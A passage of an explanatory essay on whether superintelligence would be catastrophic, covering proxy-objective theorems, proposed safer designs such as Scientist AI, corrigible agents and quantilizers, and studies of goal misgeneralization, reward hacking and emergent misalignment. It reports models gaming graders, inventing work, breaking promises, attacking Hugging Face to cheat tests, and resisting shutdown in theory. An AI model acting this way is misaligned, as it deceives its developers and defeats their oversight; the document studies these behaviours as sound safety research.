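T is the threshold, and B is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. In a simple version of the model, every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. B can then be just the share of safe outcomes. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the threshold is 0.5, D is about 4 bits.

Four bits is very little, but dividing by A can make the total enormous. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be reachable. If each outcome is reachable in only one environment in a million, the agent probably can't bring about any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify roughly a million of them.

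| Share of outcomes that are safe | Chance that a given outcome is reachable | Minimum information in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 4,000 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4 million bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 9 million bits |
| 1 in 10^301 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 500 million bits |

The variety of circumstances matters much more here than the rarity of safe outcomes, which counting arguments mostly rely on. Reducing the share of safe outcomes from one in 1,000 to one in 10^301 multiplies the requirement by about 125, while making each outcome a thousand times harder to reach multiplies it by a thousand.

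Even the last row of the table comes to only about 60 megabytes, but Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. An outcome for their coding agent is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and they think the designer would need millions or billions of such records. A network with 100 billion 16-bit weights holds a fifth of a terabyte, so it could not store that much information. But nobody has measured these quantities for a real system. The theorem shows only that the requirement could be prohibitive, and Marklund and colleagues' claim that it is prohibitive is an estimate.

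### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a perfect maximiser and a fixed proxy. It also requires that the outcomes an agent can reach are unrelated to what people want, which is an idealisation. As the three researchers note in their later paper, people evolved on Earth, so they want the oxygen it has. The worlds an agent can reach from this one therefore have some relation to human preferences.

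The theorem also requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent, so that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Under this assumption, someone who knew that people liked a certain world would have no idea whether they would like the same world with one lamp moved. Marklund and colleagues recognise this as a limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group but independent rewards for different groups. The second theorem depends on the chance of reaching some outcome in a given group.

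They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes are about equally reachable. In the special case they analyse, an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. That is plausible for narrow groups, but much less so for a broad one such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt". A broken transformer rules out some outcomes in that group but leaves many others reachable. If an agent could reach at least one outcome in each group in nine out of ten environments, the minimum in the table's first row would fall from about 4,000 bits to fewer than five.

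The theorem would then no longer show that a safe objective is hard to write. Writing one could still be hard, because the theorem gives only a minimum. The designer would also have to draw the boundaries of the groups accurately, and a maximiser would find any mistake that raised its score.

The result also depends on how the agent breaks ties between top-scoring outcomes. A proxy that gives every outcome the same score carries no information. If an agent with this proxy took the first policy on its list, it would do as well as the untrained robot. That is not a catastrophe, so the theorem would be false. Marklund and colleagues prevent this by breaking ties with a fixed list of outcomes, which takes no account of what people want or how the world is now.

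How ties are broken matters for systems with limited goals. A system whose only goal was to keep a power grid running until Friday would give the top score to a vast number of outcomes. In the model, it picks whichever of these comes first on the list, even if everything except the grid is in ruins. A real system might well leave alone whatever its goal didn't cover. But exact ties would be rare if a neural network produced the scores, because it would score almost every outcome slightly differently, and a perfect maximiser would act on the smallest difference.

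### Why a little capability is safer than a lot

Under these conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe because it takes skill to bring about an extreme outcome. An agent that made random changes to the grid's software might cause small problems, but it would need considerable competence to get even one change accepted. Similarly, a Minecraft player who presses buttons at random will hardly damage a city. The later paper acknowledges, however, that random actions could do great harm in some environments.

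Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, had already shown how optimisation can help at first and then do harm. They consider a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but they tell the system to increase only the first two. Each of the four gets a score, and total value is the sum of the scores. Because space on the site is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100.

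Suppose the scores start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. As the system raises the first two, it eventually has to take space from the others. When all four are at 5, the total is 20, and stopping there would be a success. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the first two are at about 7.1 each and the total is about 14, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in a broad class of cases the loss can be arbitrarily large if the neglected qualities can fall far enough.

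Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, optimised to some gentle degree, does better than the contemporary value. The only requirement is that some policies that look equally good in advance may turn out to be better than others. A slight preference for policies with higher scores then helps on average, as long as the scores are somewhat related to how good the policies really are. An agent that searches a vast number of policies for the highest score will probably find one that the proxy rates far too highly.

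The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and the proof constructs one by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. A proxy that a company actually uses might not be beneficial even when optimised only slightly.

Developers already limit optimisation in a similar way when they penalise a model for moving too far from its pre-trained behaviour. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), whether this works depends on the errors in the score. If the errors are unrelated to real usefulness and, like differences in human height, are almost never very large, the penalty allows the model to become more useful. If they are more like differences in wealth, where a few cases are enormous, a model can get an excellent score and be no more useful than before the extra training.

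### What could go wrong and what probably will

Cross and colleagues, in their work on the fragility of value, also study a powerful agent with an imperfect goal, but ask only whether an agent with catastrophic values could pass its developers' tests. They call values catastrophic when the result moves towards the worst outcome in the model as the agent's power increases. That is more extreme than anything in Marklund and colleagues' definition, and closer to what a malicious agent would do.

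Their railway example, in which the agent mistakenly gives a crash the highest of four scores, also shows the effect of power. One of the methods of optimisation that Cross and colleagues consider starts with all four outcomes equally likely and makes higher-scoring ones more likely as a number k, the agent's power, increases. The chance of a crash is 25% when k is 0, about 70% when k is 10, and 99.995% when k is 100. (Here, unlike on the energy grid, acting at random is not safe.)

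They also consider a world that varies continuously. The test allows small disagreements everywhere and larger ones in a small part of the world. However strict the test is, some catastrophic set of values passes it. They construct one by adding a very narrow spike to human values at the worst possible state, so that the agent likes this state best. If the spike occupied a billionth of the world, a million random checks would have about a one in a thousand chance of landing on it.

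It is also not enough for the agent to care about everything people care about, because it may weigh those things differently. Suppose people value two things, a and b, at 2a + b, while the agent values them at a + 2b, and a and b can add up to at most 10. People would choose 10 of a, which is worth 20 to them. The agent would choose 10 of b, which is worth only 10 to people. Losing half the possible value is a poor result but not a catastrophe. How much people lose from such a disagreement depends on which trade-offs are possible.

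Cross and colleagues call the spike unnatural, and expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their model doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, because it doesn't include how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. They considered assuming that training favours simple values, but a known problem with this is that simplicity depends on the language used to measure it.

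Marklund and colleagues can say what happens on average because they assume that, as human preferences vary, the reward of each outcome is independent of the rewards of the others. Their stronger conclusion is therefore no more certain than that assumption.

### Do real systems maximise a fixed objective?

Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces. Given their conditions, this is a fair claim about objectives, since any score a company uses will contain limited information about what people want, but it isn't a claim about the systems that companies train with those scores. They acknowledge in their conclusion that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then release the model with fixed weights, and that such a model is not explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective when people use it. Some researchers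 worry that it might behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

A trained model may have learned habits that earned high scores in training without learning to seek the highest score. Belrose and Pope's imagined hospital system, which generates many plans and picks the one with the best rating, is closer to the agent in the theorem, and a more thorough search would bring it closer still. How far the theorem applies to ordinary outcome-based training also depends on what the score measures. When a person rates a chatbot's answer, the rating mainly measures what the model did and reflects little of what happened in the world afterwards.

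Imperfect scores can still do harm. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research reported that models seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. We would expect this if training were reinforcing work that the scores overrate, whether or not the models are trying to maximise anything.

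The other doubtful condition is that the objective stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer would do better to keep updating it, for instance by giving feedback while the agent works or by having the agent ask when it is unsure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, people who can change the proxy at regular intervals can benefit from an agent that would otherwise make them worse off.

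A designer who can correct the agent later needs less information at the start. If the designer can see which outcomes are within reach, there is no need to consider a million alternatives, and the example above might require only about four bits. But correction only works if the agent's early mistakes are survivable and the agent accepts the corrections. The arguments about power-seeking suggest that a system maximising its present objective has a reason to resist any change to that objective, though a system that was not a maximiser to begin with might not.

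## Kinds of superintelligence proposed as safer

The theorem about catastrophic maximisers applies to a system that pursues one fixed objective as hard as it can. Researchers have proposed several kinds of superintelligence that would behave differently. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on every step being true, so reliably making one step false might be enough to keep people alive. The proposals differ mainly in which step they are meant to make false.

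### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's 2014 book sorts superintelligences by the job people give them. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own indefinitely to pursue a broad aim, such as improving human health. A tool computes what its user requests and has no aims of its own, like today's ordinary software but far more capable.

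An oracle is a superintelligence that can act only by answering questions, so it should lose any conflict with people. Its developers could keep it on an isolated computer and let out only text, or only a yes or a no. But an oracle that preferred some futures to others could still choose its answers to bring those futures about, and people who had built it to get answers would presumably take its advice.

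In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes a way to avoid training AI systems to manipulate the clients they advise. If developers score advice by how things turn out after the client hears it, they favour manipulative advice. They can instead score it by how things would turn out given that the client had already picked a certain option, so that persuading the client doesn't raise the score. Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

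A genie is a superintelligence that carries out one command at a time, so its owner can inspect the result of each command and correct mistakes with the next. This doesn't help if the first command kills everyone. Bostrom therefore considered a genie that describes the result it expects and waits for approval, which works if the description is honest and includes whatever the owner would have objected to. A sovereign, which pursues a broad goal without waiting for commands, has no such safeguard and is safe only if its makers get its goal right. Bostrom thought the difference between the two was smaller than it looks, because a genie able to carry out very large commands needs much the same powers as a sovereign.

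Some people propose building superintelligence as a tool, because software without goals has no use for power. Bostrom worried that, for hard problems, programmers specify only what counts as a solution and leave the program to search for one. A powerful enough search may return a plan that involves deceiving or overpowering people, even though the program has no goals. The user can still read the plan and reject it, which is an advantage over an agent that acts on its own plans, as long as the user can understand what the plan would do.

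### Many services instead of one mind

Drexler extends the idea of a tool to a whole economy of AI services, each built for a limited task. One of these tasks is developing further services, and AI research speeds up as more of it becomes automatic. In his model, the services together can eventually do anything a superintelligence could, without anyone needing to build a single agent that improves itself. Agents would exist, but as one type of product among many. His example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe is translation, which requires a great deal of knowledge about the world but only has to produce a text.

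Drexler's model mainly challenges the premise about goals. He uses the orthogonality thesis to answer the fear of power-seeking, arguing that if almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so can a small one that gives a system no use for power. That is correct, but like the thesis itself, it shows only what is possible. The model also makes it harder for any system to win a conflict, because many services could check each other's work, and Drexler thinks people could easily disrupt collusion between them.

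Services might, however, combine into an agent that nobody intended. This could happen if a company connected a planning service to a purchasing service and a hiring service, then removed the people in between to save time. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding this as a subject for further study. He also accepts that services could help somebody build a dangerous agent. He replies that engineers who assemble a system from parts know where the connections are and can put a person or another AI system at each one.

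The industry has only partly followed his model. Companies sell AI by the task, but the same general AI system often does the translating, programming and planning, so instructions set the limits on each task, rather than the use of separate systems.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, is developing Scientist AI, a system similar to an oracle. A user would give it a question and a possible answer, and it would estimate the probability that the answer is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but would have very few ways to act and no goals, so the proposal targets the premise that training gives a system goals nobody chose.

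Most older proposals for oracles were to confine a finished superintelligence, which might be hostile. Bengio's group instead wants to train the system so that it never acquires preferences. The group attributes unwanted goals to current training, in which models imitate people, who have goals, and are rewarded for answers people like.

To deal with imitation, software would label the data before training. It would record the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" as the fact that a certain person wrote it on a certain date. The system would have to estimate separately whether the sentence is true, as part of explaining why people wrote what they did. It would then treat a lie as evidence about the person who told it instead of an example to copy. Only such things as measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count as established facts.

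To deal with reward, the developers would never let the effects of an answer influence training. They would score the system on how well it explains a fixed set of data, and would not choose between versions by how they performed after release. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this consequence invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A forecaster rewarded for accurately predicting tomorrow's weather might, if it were powerful enough, learn to change the weather to match its predictions. If its developers trained it only on old records, it would never have gained anything by doing so.

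Some forecasts can cause what they predict. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the system predicts that the bank is sound, they may leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system that prefers only accuracy has no reason to choose one over the other. The 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. In the 2026 version, a separate program chooses between such forecasts using rules that people can inspect.

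The 2026 paper also gives a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would probably cause serious harm even with a safety filter checking its answers:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do about equally well in training, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

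Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor would usually have to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in a coordinated way, to get a harmful plan past the filter, and few predictors do this by accident. This is a counting argument, like the one for doom but with the opposite conclusion. Both are weak because they depend on how far training departs from the count, and nobody has measured this departure, C, for a real system. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. This gives their argument more support than the simple counting argument for doom has, but the theorem assumes a limit on C without proving one.

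The proposal could fail if something like an agent formed inside the network even without a reward for it. Bengio and colleagues answer that such an agent would have to appear in the written explanations behind the system's estimates, or else distort many estimates in a consistent direction. The distortion would make the predictor less accurate, so training would work against it. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words. Their safety case also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built on top of the predictor.

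### Agents that accept correction

Developers who want an agent could try to build one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Researchers call such an agent corrigible. If its goals were wrong at first, people could correct them. The proposal is a response to the claim that people will not get a second try.

In the off-switch game, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues published in 2016, an agent has a reason to let people switch it off because it is unsure what they want and believes that they know better. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If a person decides, and always allows a good plan and stops a bad one, the result is worth 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, an average of 6, so the agent lets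 the person decide.

This reason gets weaker as the agent learns. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than going ahead as long as e is below 40%. Once the agent is 99% sure that its plan is good, waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than 1% of the time. A superintelligence would be sure of many things. That would be fine if it were right about what people want, but an agent that started with a mistaken idea of what they want could become confident and stop deferring to them.

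In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues examined another approach, compensating the agent for being switched off. If finishing a job is worth 100 to the agent, its designers make shutdown worth 100 too, so it has no reason to resist. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working, or to put one in any new system it builds. The four researchers found no formula that produced all the behaviour they wanted.

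A more practical approach is to train the disposition directly, by rewarding a model for accepting correction in a wide range of situations. The aim is for the model to accept correction out of habit, not because of a calculation whose result might later change. Anthropic, for instance, tells its Claude models in a published constitution not to undermine human oversight. Such a habit might not survive a large increase in ability. Developers can test it at each stage, but only in situations they can set up.

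### Good actions instead of the best one

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a system that limits how hard it optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the system starts with a range of possible actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top part, such as the best 10%, and picks one at random according to the weights. Even if its goal is somewhat wrong, the system seldom takes the bizarre actions that would make that goal lethal.

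*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a misleading score that also works for comparing a quantilizer with the alternatives. A system can give one of three answers:

| Answer | How often the system gives it before optimisation | Score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

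A maximiser always gives answer C, the worst of the three. With no optimisation, the average quality is about 0.74. A quantilizer that keeps the top 51% gives answer C about 4% of the time (2 in 51) and answer A the rest of the time, for an average quality of 0.88.

Taylor proved that picking from the top 10% multiplies the expected hidden harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. If ordinary human behaviour would cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, the 10% quantilizer would cause one at most once in 100 million. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, where you don't have to trust every apple.

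The guarantee gets much weaker over a series of decisions, and Taylor noted that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system draws from the top 10% at every step, the factor of 10 compounds, so after six steps a particular sequence of actions could be a million times more likely than it was originally. *When to use quantilization* also points out that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, quantilizing has no guarantee, and only straightforward imitation of people does. But imitating people would produce at most a faster human mind, without abilities that people lack.

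Nobody has a complete record of how people would act in every situation, so developers would have to get the weights from a model that predicts it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that relying on such a model can remove much of the protection. The agent they study is closely related to the quantilizer. It seeks reward but has to stay close to a model trained to imitate trustworthy people.

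In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful imitator cannot reliably predict what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take, especially simple ones. An agent constrained to stay close to the imitator can therefore wait for something unprecedented to happen, then follow a plan for getting nearly the highest possible reward without violating the constraint. More data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because new things keep happening. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model under a constraint of this type, it exploited simple behaviour that the original model had not ruled out, with bad but not catastrophic results.

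Their solution is an imitator that asks a person for help whenever it is unsure. In theory this restores the protection, but the exact method needs far too much computation to run, and they could not test it. Even a perfect limit on optimisation would not improve the score being optimised. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes that developers need to limit how far a system drifts from trusted behaviour and to improve the reward.

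### Superhuman in one field

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 its predictions for many proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, and it has since predicted more than 200 million structures, which no group of people could do. But it has no information about people, governments or its own off switch, so it could not win a conflict with humanity.

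A system this narrow is not a superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because its ability is not general. A few dozen such systems might still provide much of what people hope for from a superintelligence, such as new drugs and materials. Some proposed bans would exempt them. Bengio and colleagues think even agents could be reasonably safe if their developers restricted both their knowledge and their actions to one field, such as driving, although several narrow agents might collude.

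The usual objection to a superintelligence limited to one field is that important problems involve several. Getting a cure to patients takes chemistry, clinical trials, money and persuasion. People can do the other parts themselves, but more slowly. A worse problem is that some fields are dangerous. A system that was superhuman only at designing viruses could help somebody kill an enormous number of people, even if the system had no goals. Restricting access would help, but safety would then depend on who had access rather than on the kind of system.

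### Architecture and upbringing

Ben Goertzel, a developer who once headed research at the institute that became MIRI, puts more hope in raising a superintelligence well than in restricting it. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he disputes the premise that its goals will leave no place for people. Like other critics of the counting argument, he objects that nobody will pick a mind at random. He expects a system's values to depend on its architecture, on who owns and controls it, and on the work it does while it is still learning. In his view, a system that learns by working in education and health care should turn out better than one built to maximise a company's profits or an army's success. He also wants thousands or millions of people to share in governing it, so that it does not absorb the narrow aims of a single owner.

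He accepts the orthogonality thesis in theory, but says that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. He points out that mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals.

A defender of the orthogonality thesis might attribute this pattern to evolutionary history rather than intelligence. Mammals feed their young and many live in groups, so natural selection favoured attachment to others. Octopuses are also clever, but they live mostly alone, never know their parents, and do not seem particularly compassionate. If compassion comes from a history of parental care and group life, a machine without that history would not get it from intelligence alone.

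This reply counts against the idea that intelligence brings kindness, but much less against the idea that upbringing does, which is the more promising part of Goertzel's position. The orthogonality thesis does not rule out a good result from the right upbringing, but nobody knows which upbringing would work on a mind that lacks a child's inherited feelings. Goertzel's own attempt is Hyperon, which he is designing for self-understanding and moral agency, though he says it comes with no guarantee. He may also be closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than he thinks, because, as a reader's comment under the essay points out, their claim is about systems built with something like current techniques, and Goertzel says Hyperon is very different from those.

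### Would autonomous agents win the market?

Even if one of these designs worked, customers might prefer an agent that does the whole job without waiting for anyone. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose their own data, experiments and calculations. Drexler, by contrast, thought that general agents offered no compelling value beyond what services could provide, and that competition gave people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

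The evidence so far mostly supports Branwen. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents by 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, predicts that agents that optimise less hard would lose too much performance to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to training based only on short-term results and a separate signal of approval for steps that seem sensible. In one experiment, this training prevented language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps.

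A safe kind does not have to replace agents to be useful, however. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to work alongside them as a guardrail. An agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and software blocks the action if the probability is too high. Customers could keep the agents they like. But the predictor would have to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so it would still have to keep up in the race, and a company could save money by leaving it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties. (Whether safe systems could stop a lethal one that somebody else had built is a further question.)

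### Adding a loop and tools

A predictor becomes an agent if somebody repeatedly asks it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, and adds the result to the next question. A short program can do this. In spring 2023, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, a program called AutoGPT was doing it with that model, though not very well. The same method could turn an oracle or a general planning service into an agent. It wouldn't work with AlphaFold, which can't answer questions about what to do next.

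Bengio and colleagues raise this danger themselves. They propose having another copy of the predictor check each question and answer, and withholding answers that are too likely to lead to harm. This is a sensible precaution while the system runs on its developer's computers, but anyone who stole the weights could remove the check.

Conversion might not bring back all of the original danger, though. The user would have typed in the new agent's goal, so anybody could read it. If the predictor was still honest, the user could also ask what a plan would do to people and get a truthful answer. The danger from hidden goals would be much smaller, but a written goal can still be a bad one. A user who typed "cure cancer as fast as possible", and never asked about side effects, would have built something close to the maximiser in Marklund and colleagues' theorem.

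LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing Scientist AI and is also interested in agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the present safety case does not cover agents built on the predictor, and that LawZero is currently researching such extensions.

### What developers are building

Scientist AI is now a funded project but not yet a product. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). In September 2026, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

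Much of the design is still missing. The 2026 paper sets out what the labelling software has to achieve but gives no finished method. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the proposed ways of generating and weighing theories only on specialised problems, with networks much smaller than the leading models. As a short-term measure, the paper suggests training an existing model further to turn it into a guardrail. The stronger guarantees would require training a new model from scratch, because an existing one has already learned to imitate people.

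Present training may be unable to produce the kinds of superintelligence that nearly all these proposals describe. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that every design here would be safe and still hold that a superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. The most encouraging answer is that some of these kinds already exist in weaker forms. AlphaFold is a neural network trained mostly on known protein structures. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, a language model fresh from pre-training has no goals, and usually acquires them when developers train it to follow instructions and please people. Scientist AI would also use neural networks, with different data and a different score, so building it would be a much smaller step than writing a mind by hand. But nobody has shown that it would be competitive or stay free of goals at superhuman levels.

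Companies that use the word "superintelligence" mostly use it to name an ambition. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the aim as "personal superintelligence", an assistant that knows its users well and helps them with their own goals. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product but did not say what kind of system it would be. Microsoft's plans come closest to describing a different kind of superintelligence. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would tend to be specific to one field and have limited autonomy, with medicine as an early example.

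No product on sale meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, not even the assistants that companies sell under that name. Those assistants are general models built by pre-training and then reinforcement learning, like their competitors' models, so the label doesn't indicate a different kind of system. A buyer can't tell from the name whether one of them has goals of its own.

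## What current AI systems show about the kinds that training produces

Researchers can learn about a model's goals by training it, changing its circumstances and seeing what it still does. They have tried this on small models that play video games and on leading language models. The results give a rough idea of which kinds of minds, out of all those possible, current training methods produce.

### A player that runs to the right

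*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in unfamiliar surroundings. It can become incompetent, or it can stay competent but pursue something else. In the paper's CoinRun experiment, an agent that had earned its rewards by collecting a coin at the end of the level kept running there after the researchers moved the coin. It still dodged the monsters and obstacles, so it was competently pursuing something other than the intended goal.

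The researchers then tried to find out what the agent was pursuing instead. In training, the coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall or just to go right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the system also had a part called the critic, which estimated how much reward was coming and gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So one small system had learned two different wrong targets, and it is a stretch to call either a final goal.

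In a maze game, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. When researchers then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had been consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape.

More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for the coin wherever it was. Another follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reported a method that let an agent work out the right goal after the coin had moved, without further reward. But in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese near one corner, Langosco's group had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner. Developers also have to know which substitute goal to rule out, which is easy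 with a coin and a wall but much harder when the task is to be a good assistant.

### Aiming at the grader

Language models sometimes score well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model could do this, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, the model has to summarise some articles, but one of the files is empty, and the program that checks the work looks only at its format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and invented a summary for the empty file. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording sales that do not count. Every leading model tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most often and the two Claude models least.

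To test whether reinforcement learning was responsible for cheating, the researchers compared four open models before and after such training. Cheating rose by 32% to 170%, depending on the model. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others, which would make sense if the models learned to cheat while learning to program. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a larger increase, from 0.6% of the time for DeepSeek-V3 to 13.9% for a version with added reinforcement learning. That comparison is only suggestive, since it covers a single family of models.

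None of this shows whether a model has picked up some bad habits or has learned to aim at the score. A model that aims at the score behaves exactly like one that aims at what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Adding more varied tasks, which worked in the coin example, doesn't help tell these models apart if the grader is also right about the new tasks.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what the model believes about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. They then gave each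 copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. These versions came from a training run aimed at ability, with no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. They are still fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a system that follows the grader against its developers' wishes. They do not show whether such a system values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

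The most serious real case so far is from July 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by MIRI, reports that OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) adds that the models had noted in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They identified the rule correctly and broke it anyway, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that understanding what people want is different from pursuing it. However, the models seem to have been after a test result, which is a narrow and short-lived aim.

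It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, though each found an exception in one company's models, and a third that found the opposite. Findings about a single model also conflict. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review Claude Opus 4.8's work on a set of programming problems, and the auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successes. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested the same model on twenty other tasks and concluded that the cheating people had reported in earlier Claude models was no longer a problem in recent ones.

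Both findings may be right, since *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that whether agents cheat at all depends largely on the task. Agents cheated in most runs on one of its tasks, but in none on a set of competition mathematics problems. A low cheating rate on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence about a task that offers different ways to cheat, and a superintelligence would presumably notice many more ways.

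### Narrow training with broad effects

Optimists about alignment hope that good traits are linked, so that developers need not get every detail of a model's behaviour right separately. The best evidence for such links comes from experiments that made models worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and does not warn the user. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some saying that AI should enslave humanity. Another model, trained on the same flawed code but with examples in which the user had asked for it for a security class, stayed close to normal. The misalignment seems to have spread less because of the flawed code itself than because of what supplying it implied about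 the assistant's character.

Training a model on bad advice has much the same effect as training it on bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained narrowly on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport. On 168 questions outside those fields, 27%, 35% and 27% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned.

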